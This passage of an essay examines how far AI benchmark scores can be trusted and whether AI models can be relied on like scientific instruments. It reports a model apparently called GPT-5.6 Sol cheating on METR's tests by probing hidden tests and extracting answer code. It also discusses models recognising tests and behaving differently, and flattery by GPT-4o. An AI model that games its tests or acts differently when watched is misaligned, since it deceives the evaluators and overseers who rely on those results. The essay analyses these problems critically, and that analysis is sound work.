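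The same tests can pass bad work. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, asked four people who maintain three of the projects to review 296 code changes written by AI. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. To estimate how inconsistent their judgments were, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, they rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, and models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

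Some code was rejected because it was untidy, and some because it didn't solve the problem or broke something else. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The study also doesn't cover models released after 2025.

One of its results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. When METR's reviewers looked at work that had failed the tests, they found valid solutions for only one task out of 27. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%. A task with an unfair test may also attract many wrong solutions. And a strong model's repeated failures are more likely than a weaker model's to involve unfair tasks, because weaker models also fail many fair ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for the benchmark's error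 rate. OpenAI's minimum of 16.4% is well above that, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found that it had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Human reviewers thought 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, so some of those passes may have been for incomplete work.

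### What to do with a model that cheats

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It gives a model software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple curve of this kind is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

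In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.

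A made-up example shows why the estimates come out in that order. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%. If the testers discard the attempts with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. With b equal to 1, the time horizons are 10.7, 21.3 and 37.3 hours. A flatter curve would spread them further apart.

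Each rule measures something slightly different. An employer who would throw away dishonest work should count it as a failure. But counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have done the task properly if someone had stopped it from cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, and its 95% interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

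METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. METR also noticed the model reasoning about the evaluation (evaluation awareness). It warned that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Averages, rankings and votes

Testers finally combine hundreds of results into one score, and even a simple percentage depends on how many tasks they include. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the rest don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for one of its earlier models. These omissions probably have little effect on the scores. In the worst case, a model that solved all of Epoch's 484 tasks and none of the other 16 would score 3.2 points higher than it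 would on the full set.

Combining different tests into one score can make more difference. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra was far ahead of Sol even with the Standard harness. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks, and on the version current at Astra's launch, OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Depending on which of the two results they saw, readers might think that OpenAI had barely improved its model or that it had built a new kind of system.

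Some leaderboards rank models by popular vote. On LMArena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Software converts the votes into ratings, such that a model with a lead of d points should win this share of its contests:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. Votes capture qualities that are hard to write into an answer key, such as whether an explanation is clear. Voters also reward whatever they like, including flattery, as GPT-4o's users did in their ratings.

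These rankings have caused disputes over which version of a model a company submits. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by publishing results from an internal version. Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

A company can also gain an advantage by testing several private versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose it enters ten equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. This advantage is modest, since a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of contests, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. The company may gain more by finding a version that voters actually prefer. That is fine if it releases the same version, but customers can't use a version that exists only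 on the leaderboard.

### Contamination

A test is supposed to show what a model can do with problems it hasn't seen. If the model's training text included the problems and answers, which is called contamination, the test partly measures memory. Contamination is difficult to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because all 12 of its source projects publish their code and its history.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 rounds. Another model judged whether the answers contained details that were not in the questions, and people checked the most serious cases. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

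All three had evidently seen some of the material, but examples like these can't show how many points they gained from it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible, and these are worth 6.2 percentage points. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the task never described and a roughly correct date for when the project had introduced it. GPT-5.2 may have solved others by luck or good inference.

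Developers can get better evidence by writing tasks too recent to be in the training data. OpenAI did this for Astra with software flaws from June to August 2026. On the original ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. On the new flaws, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also have been harder. Astra beat Sol on both sets, but its lead was 21.5 points on the original and 33.5 on the new flaws, where it was also far from a perfect score.

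### What one score supports

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* adapts a procedure from psychological testing to decide how much a score can support. The steps are to state the desired conclusion exactly, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Suppose the manager of a software company reads that a model scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and concludes that it will fix about four out of five bugs her customers report.

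For that to follow, the score must first be a good estimate of how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks is large enough. With 500, the standard error is

√(0.809 × 0.191 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

But the tasks must also be independent of the model's training, and the evidence of contamination counts against that.

Next, performance on these 12 Python projects must carry over to her company's code. That code may be in another language, and if it is private, the model has probably never seen it. Passing the tests must also mean that a bug is properly fixed, but METR's maintainers rejected about half the work that passed. If the manager wants to let the model change the code without supervision, she also has to consider how much harm a bad fix could do.

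She might make the weaker claim that one model is better than another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* makes a good case for trusting rankings more than scores in image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same.

Rankings on SWE-bench Verified may be less stable. Companies choose their own training text, so one model's may contain more of the answers than another's. METR also found that GPT-5 wrote considerably worse code than Anthropic's models in ways that the automatic tests didn't detect. The manager can therefore learn very little from a difference of two or three points. She can conclude that a model that scores 80% is better at fixing bugs in Python than one that scores 40%. She can then try the leading models on a few dozen bugs that her own staff fixed last month.

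### How 99.9% lost its conditions

In the opening paragraphs of its announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning a harness. A table further down listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is the fair comparison and still a very large improvement over Sol.

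The technology site The Next Web reported the 99.9% and the 7.8% together in its launch coverage but left out the information in the footnote. Another of its articles, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, and called this "third-party verification of a genuine jump". ARC Prize had run the test itself, but Kamradt was referring to results with the adapter, and a reader would not have known that ARC Prize also had a much lower figure for the same model.

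In Latour's terms, these articles used the score in a positive modality, as a premise for claims about what Astra could do. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later went back to how ARC Prize had produced the score, set out both results, and admitted that the publication's own reporting had left out the difference. Its headline overstates the harness's role. The 62.7% also came from a harness, and Sol scored far below 99.9% on the public games when OpenAI gave it the same two settings. The harness accounts for much of the difference between Astra's two scores, but Astra is also far better at the games than Sol.

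Reporters could have avoided the mistake on the first day, because ARC Prize had published the full table and one extra clause was enough to say that the two scores came from different software. Buntz (2026) put both results in a 3 September headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

### Who found the faults

The people who run or use these tests found most of the faults themselves. Epoch revised its own mathematics problems, METR declined to endorse its own time horizon estimate, and ARC Prize published the less flattering result beside the one that OpenAI preferred. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified, then published the evidence against it. These disclosures are a good reason to trust these organisations more than ones that have never reported a mistake, because a benchmark with no known errors may simply not have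 been audited.

Self-correction still depends on which results people choose to check. OpenAI started its audit of SWE-bench Verified when progress on the test had slowed, and reviewed tasks that its model kept failing. It investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score was surprisingly low. A developer has less reason to be puzzled by a high score, and an audit of failures can't find tasks that let bad work pass. Only METR's maintainers showed how common those tasks were. But OpenAI doesn't always limit its checks to errors that hurt its models. It reported contamination in its own GPT-5.2, and it withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro after scores there had risen above 80%.

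Corrections can also come late. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and its audit of the benchmark in February 2026. During the year and a half in between, companies cited scores on the benchmark when they announced models.

Outside evaluators often depend on the companies they evaluate. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

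Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model, its settings and the grading are still changing. He wants companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Epoch already does something like this on its page for SWE-bench Verified, which has dated entries with version numbers. In February 2026, Epoch reported there that a major upgrade of the harness and token limits had significantly improved models' results. Forlini had to use an internet archive to find out that OpenAI's figures had changed.

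## Whether AI models can be trusted as instruments are, 2020 to 2026

Scientists already trust many devices whose workings they can't follow, so opacity alone is not a reason to distrust an AI model. They rely on other evidence, such as a thermometer's readings at known temperatures or its agreement with a different device. Philosophers of science disagree about whether AI models can be trusted on the same kinds of evidence.

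Mitchell (2019) argues in *Instrumental Perspectivism* that the same standards apply. She compares machine learning with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which biologists use to work out the shapes of proteins. An experimenter puts a concentrated protein solution in a strong magnetic field, which lines up the nuclei of its hydrogen atoms. A pulse of radio waves knocks them out of line, and they give off radio signals as they return. Nearby nuclei slightly alter one another's signals, so the experimenter can infer the distances and angles between atoms, and from those the protein's shape.

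Nobody can check an NMR result by looking at the atoms. Scientists trust it partly because the theory of how magnetic fields affect nuclei explains why the signals carry information about distance. That theory covers nuclei in general, so an experimenter can use NMR to choose between two proposed shapes for a molecule without assuming that either is correct.

Scientists also trust NMR because laboratories can repeat one another's results, which took ten years to achieve. An attempt in 1936 produced no measurable signal, and physicists who reported one in 1941 could not repeat it well enough. Two laboratories succeeded in 1946. In 1970, Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR and X-ray crystallography could give similar shapes for proteins, even though NMR used dissolved protein and crystallography used crystals. Mitchell calls this agreement between methods "convergence".

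Mitchell thinks a machine learning system needs the same support as an instrument: a theory of its learning method, results that others can repeat, and agreement with other methods. When AI researchers found in 2018 that they could not reproduce some benchmark results, people spoke of a "replication crisis", which suggests that the field already accepts this standard. She does not claim that any particular system meets it.

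Trust in an AI model is harder to justify than the comparison with instruments suggests. An NMR physicist has a theory that connects the signal to the distance she wants to measure. A theory of learning explains how training reduces a model's errors, but not what the finished model responds to. Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people can build such models with almost no knowledge of the field they are for, though they need that knowledge to use the results.

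Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence when they have learned from the same data. If two methods are each wrong in 10% of cases for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in only 1%. Two models that learned the same mistaken labels could be wrong in the same 10%, and a scientist could not detect those errors by comparing the models.

### Duede's argument

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. However, Duede argues that none of the familiar answers explains what justifies them.

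The most obvious reason to trust a model as an instrument is its record on data that its developers held back during training. But models that work very differently can get the same score. Suppose two networks each classify 95% of a hospital's scans correctly as cancer or not. One responds to tumours, and the other to a mark that the scanner in the cancer ward leaves on its pictures. At a hospital whose scanners leave no mark, the first network may still do well while the other does little better than guessing. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, calls such errors shortcuts and explains that scientists have trouble anticipating them because the features a network uses often match no human concept.

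Duede adds that unusual events are collectively common in many fields, so a model will keep receiving kinds of cases that its test data did not include. Testers can still estimate its overall accuracy closely. If they pick 10,000 cases at random from those the model will receive, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, however unusual some cases are. Unusual cases matter more when one of them could do more harm than all the ordinary mistakes combined, or when people start using the model somewhere with different unusual cases.

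Instruments have a physical link to what they measure, as well as a track record. A Geiger counter contains a gas in an electric field. A radioactive particle passing through knocks an electron loose, that electron frees others, and the counter registers the charge. Duede calls such an instrument physically mediated, because something in the world causes the reading. Users have to find out when the cause operates reliably, but they don't have to understand it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes without an adequate theory of refraction, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids long before anyone knew about pH.

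In Duede's view, a trained network has no such causal link to the world. It is a mathematical function whose output a person with enough time could work out on paper. The computer's circuits matter only because they do the calculation faster.

A computer simulation also only does arithmetic, yet scientists trust many simulations. Duede calls these simulations theoretically mediated. Someone who simulates a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) chooses the equations and a method of solving them in small steps, and knows from mathematics when the method works. She can't check every step, but she knows what the steps are for. With a neural network, she would know the arithmetic but not what principle it follows, if any, so she couldn't say where that principle stops applying.

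Duede wrote that existing methods of explaining networks showed only how a particular output would change with the input. Researchers have since gone further. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, traced how a language model added 36 and 59. Their explanation is closer to the kind of rule Duede wanted, but a few traced examples are far from explaining the whole model.

The remaining possibility is to trust a model as one trusts an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because the mathematician who proved it is respected and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Like Hardwig, Duede thinks this is sound only because there is a proof for somebody to examine. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them. Some software highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output, but it works by estimating how the network would respond to a slightly different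 picture, which doesn't let anyone examine the network's reasons as mathematicians examine a proof.

This objection doesn't apply when a language model writes out a proof, because mathematicians can check the proof and rely on it regardless of where it came from. Duede agrees that opacity does no harm when scientists can verify an output independently.

Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from experiments on the models themselves. The argument is strongest against relying on a test score alone. It is weaker as a proof that AI models are unlike all earlier instruments, because some of those instruments also rely partly on learned models. A pulse oximeter, for example, depends on a physical effect, but it also uses a very small learned model, the calibration curve that manufacturers fit to data from volunteers.

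### Instruments that learn

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, focuses more on how learning changes measurement than on what kind of thing an AI model is. Traditionally, somebody decides in advance how an instrument will turn what it detects into a number, which scientists then interpret. A model that estimates a physical quantity from photographs instead gets that rule from training, so the choice of photographs, the labels and the formula that penalises mistakes all become part of the measurement.

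The penalty formula alone can change a reading. Suppose a model estimates the ages of trees from photographs of their trunks, and three trees whose photographs look identical are 40, 50 and 120 years old. If training penalises the square of each error, the best single estimate x minimises

(x − 40)² + (x − 50)² + (x − 120)²

The best estimate is the mean, 70, if training penalises the square of each error, and the median, 50, if it penalises the size of each error without squaring it. Two laboratories could therefore use the same photographs and labels, make no mistakes, and build instruments whose readings for the same tree differ by 20 years. A forester who saw only the reading would not know that the laboratory had chosen how to penalise errors.

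Žliobaitė argues that the usual safeguards are still essential but no longer enough. Calibration may show how a model performs on one dataset but not on another. When two laboratories get different results from systems with the same name, the cause may be different training data or an update rather than the experiment. A single confidence score can hide whether the problem is noisy data, a poor model or an unfamiliar setting. Scientists who use a model often can't see its training data, and its makers may know little about the science.

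Human choices affected instruments long before machine learning, as the choice of volunteers did for oximeters. Žliobaitė acknowledges that this kind of uncertainty is familiar and has only moved inside the instrument. But hidden choices are harder to find in a network with millions of adjustable numbers, because an engineer can't draw it and look for odd bends as she can with an oximeter's curve.

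### Who answers for an opaque tool

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI breaks the chain of trust between scientists and the people who build their instruments. A biologist who can't explain her NMR spectrometer can trust the engineers who built it, because they understand it and will answer for it. Many philosophers think that modern science needs such trust between people, since researchers can't check everything their colleagues do. By trust they mean more than reliance, because a colleague who fakes data betrays the people who trusted him, while a rope that snaps only disappoints the climber.

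On this view, a scientist can rely on software that classifies images but can't trust it. Nor does she have anybody to trust in its place, Koskinen argues, because if even the developers can't follow how the software reaches its results, none of them can take full responsibility for it. Researchers once designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. A scientist would probably notice such an obvious mistake, but she might miss a subtler one, and the developers might not know to warn her about it.

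Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and her software could count as one extended agent, much as some philosophers count a notebook as part of its owner's memory. This doesn't solve the problem, because the scientist would still have to vouch for steps that neither she nor anyone she trusts can examine.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Parents take responsibility for the damage their three-year-old does, although they don't understand what goes on in his brain. Researchers can't fully understand their own thinking either, so by Koskinen's standard nobody could take responsibility for a human scientist's conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough for developers to be able to design, monitor and control a system so that it is reliable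 and follows accepted procedures.

Peters also warns that Koskinen's standard could excuse AI companies. If responsibility required full understanding, a company could escape it by selling a product nobody understands. Scientists can sometimes avoid opaque models, because many machine learning models are transparent, and simple ones often do as well as neural networks on well-organised data.

Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask. But the example of the child shows only who must pay for a broken window, not why anyone should believe what the child says. To believe a model's output, a scientist needs to know that somebody has checked how reliable it is. Peters's definition of responsibility requires developers to be able to check this, but a scientist still has to find out whether they did.

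### When demonstrated reliability is enough

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) defends computational reliabilism, the view that scientists may trust the results of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, even when they can't follow its calculations. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources: verifying that the program calculates correctly and validating its results against the world; testing whether the results survive changes to the assumptions; looking at past successes and failures; and drawing on expert knowledge. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the view to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying them by explaining their inner workings.

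This answers much of Duede's objection, because a test score is only part of the evidence. In the two-hospital example, scientists could tell the networks apart without examining the inside of either one, by trying both on scans from elsewhere or by asking a radiologist to look at the scans they got wrong.

Koskinen rightly complains that computational reliabilism doesn't say who is responsible if a result is wrong. But good evidence of reliability can settle whether a result deserves belief even if nobody has settled who is responsible for it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* connects the two questions by arguing that people who act on a system's results can't responsibly assume the results are correct, and must assess whether the system is trustworthy.

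Demonstrated reliability is enough to justify belief in an output only if the system in use is the one people tested, the new cases resemble the test cases, and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A chemist assumes all this about her thermometer with hardly a thought. These assumptions are harder to make about an AI model, and how much harder depends on the model.

### AlphaFold and its confidence score

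Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, like NMR, is used to work out the shape of a protein, but it does so by predicting the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures in a public archive of experimental results. Unlike the theory behind NMR, it is tuned to known proteins, and it may do worse on kinds that experimenters have rarely managed to study.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest to predict the structures of proteins from their sequences before the structures are made public. It was far more accurate than any other entrant, and memorisation could not explain the result because the structures were not available to learn.

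AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score is an estimate of how well the prediction would do on a particular accuracy test if someone found the true structure. The test looks at the distances from one amino acid to its neighbours and counts how many are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, an ångström being a ten-billionth of a metre. Suppose an amino acid has 20 neighbours, and 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the predicted distances fall within those limits. Its accuracy is

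(60% + 80% + 90% + 100%) / 4 = 82.5%

or 82.5 on the scale of 0 to 100. During training, AlphaFold could compare its estimates of this number with the real ones. For a new protein it has only the estimate. A score of 90 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance that the whole prediction is right. It concerns distances near one amino acid, and two halves of a protein can each have the right shape but sit at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate of that error.

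Experimenters can check both the shape AlphaFold predicts for a protein and the confidence score it gives. Crystallographers send X-rays through a crystal of the protein, use the resulting pattern to calculate a map of its electrons, and see whether the predicted atoms fit the map. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues did this in a 2023 study. They made their maps with an automated procedure that started from AlphaFold predictions and rebuilt them to fit the X-ray data, without reference to the structures already in the public archive. Many predictions fitted very closely, but in other cases even parts with very high confidence scores were in the wrong place. The use of predictions in making the maps can't explain these mismatches, because any leftover influence would have tended to improve the fit. The team concluded that biologists should treat AlphaFold's predictions as valuable hypotheses,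 which speed up experiments but don't replace them.

AlphaFold thus meets most of the criteria of computational reliabilism, including a blind test, an independent standard and a record of failures. Its confidence scores help biologists decide where to spend their time. Biologists can act on this evidence without knowing how the network predicts a protein's structure.

### Models that recognise a test

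Some language models can tell that they are being tested, a problem that AlphaFold, as far as anyone knows, does not have. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each one was to be a test. In a random pair of one test and one real example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher probability about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached about 92%.

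These figures are for models that are now more than a year old, and they don't show whether the models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has some evidence on how recognising a test affects behaviour. In about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Interfering with a model's internals can have other effects, so the experiment doesn't prove that recognising the test had kept the model's behaviour good.

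A model need not be trying to deceive anyone. If it concludes that a situation is invented, it may treat the task as a puzzle or a piece of fiction. But the testers still get a misleading result. Suppose a model does something harmful in a share r of the cases it takes to be real, and never in cases it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share a of the tests, and mistakes a share b of real cases for tests, then

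harm rate in tests = r × (1 − a)

harm rate in use = r × (1 − b)

If r is 2%, a is 80% and b is 10%, testers will find harm in 0.4% of cases and users will find it in 1.8%, four and a half times as often. Running ten times as many tests would only give a more precise estimate of 0.4%. The testers could correct the figure, as a chemist corrects a thermometer reading, only if they knew a and b.

Calibration assumes that a device responds to the standard as it responds to everything else. Mercury, for example, expands by the same amount whether or not a chemist is checking it. Weber and his critics disputed whether a metal bar would respond to an electrical push as it would to a gravitational wave, but nobody suggested that the bar might detect which one it was receiving and change its response.

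Other machines have changed their behaviour during tests because people designed them to. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road. Engineers had written that rule, so others could find and remove it. A language model can acquire a similar tendency from training without anyone writing it, which makes it harder to find.

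### A thermometer, AlphaFold and a chatbot

The table compares a mercury thermometer, a saved copy of AlphaFold 2 and a language model that a company offers as an online service.

| | Thermometer | AlphaFold 2 | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mapping from input to output | Yes | Nearly, with the same settings and databases | Often not, because of random sampling and hidden instructions |
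| Independent standard | Melting ice and steam | Structures found by experiment | Available for some tasks, missing for many open questions |
| Theory of operation | Mercury expands when heated | Training method understood, learned rules mostly not | Training method understood, learned rules mostly not |
| Known error | Measured at fixed points | Estimated for each part of a prediction | Varies with task and wording, usually with no figure attached |
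| Known limits of use | A range of temperatures | Partly known, for example untested for the effects of many mutations | Poorly known, because people ask it almost anything |
| Stability after sale | Slow drift | A saved copy stays the same | The company can change it without notice |
| Reaction to being tested | None | None known | Some models recognise tests and may act differently |

AlphaFold is closer to the thermometer than to the chatbot in most rows, and the main exception is the theory of operation. AlphaFold and the chatbot are both opaque neural networks, so opacity can't explain most of the difference between them. Much of the difference comes from AlphaFold's narrow task, which lets experimenters say exactly what would count as a mistake.

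AI models and other instruments differ in opacity by degree. Galileo could not fully explain his telescope, and researchers can explain small parts of what a language model does. Ratti also treats scientists' control over their tools as a matter of degree. Their control grows as they get better at showing that a tool meets their field's standards and at explaining how it produced a result. Biologists can do both with the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA. They can show that AlphaFold meets their standards much better than they can explain how it produced a result. Training data's influence is a matter of degree too, since even an oximeter's calibration curve depends on data.

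Two of the differences are differences in kind. A thermometer measures temperature, but a general chatbot doesn't measure any one quantity. It might translate a letter, name a drug and judge a business plan, and no single error figure could cover all three. For the business plan, there may be no correct answer to compare it with. A language model's reaction to being tested is also a difference in kind, at least from a measuring instrument, because it undermines the evidence that would otherwise make up for the model's opacity.

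### What standards could change

Deployed models are less stable than instruments, but people could largely remove this difference. A company could give every version a permanent number, announce changes and keep old versions available to customers who have tested them. These steps don't require understanding the model any better. Under such a policy, GPT-4o's users could have chosen when to accept the update that caused it to flatter them.

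Standards bodies already do similar work for other technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, prepared the speech tests of the 1980s. It also tests face recognition software, which developers submit and NIST runs on photographs they haven't seen. In 2019 it reported that many programs falsely matched people from some demographic groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. An average over everyone would have hidden this, as it hid differences in oximeter accuracy by skin colour.

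A similar programme for language models could keep test questions secret, fix the harness and the number of attempts, and report errors separately for different tasks and groups of users. Buyers would know more about a model's error and where it stops being reliable. Courts could use the results too, since under the draft of Rule 707 they would consider whether anyone has validated an AI system in circumstances like those of the case. NIST's face recognition tests also show a limit of this approach, because they can measure how often software picks the wrong face but can't stop detectives from putting that face in a lineup.

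Standards would help less with the two differences of kind. A standards body can define good tests for translation or for naming drugs, but it can't supply a correct answer where experts disagree about what a good answer is. It could address evaluation awareness by requiring companies to check samples of real use as well as test results, as the researchers did when they tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. Rare failures would still be hard to catch. If a model does serious harm in an average of one in 100,000 conversations, an inspector who reads 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.
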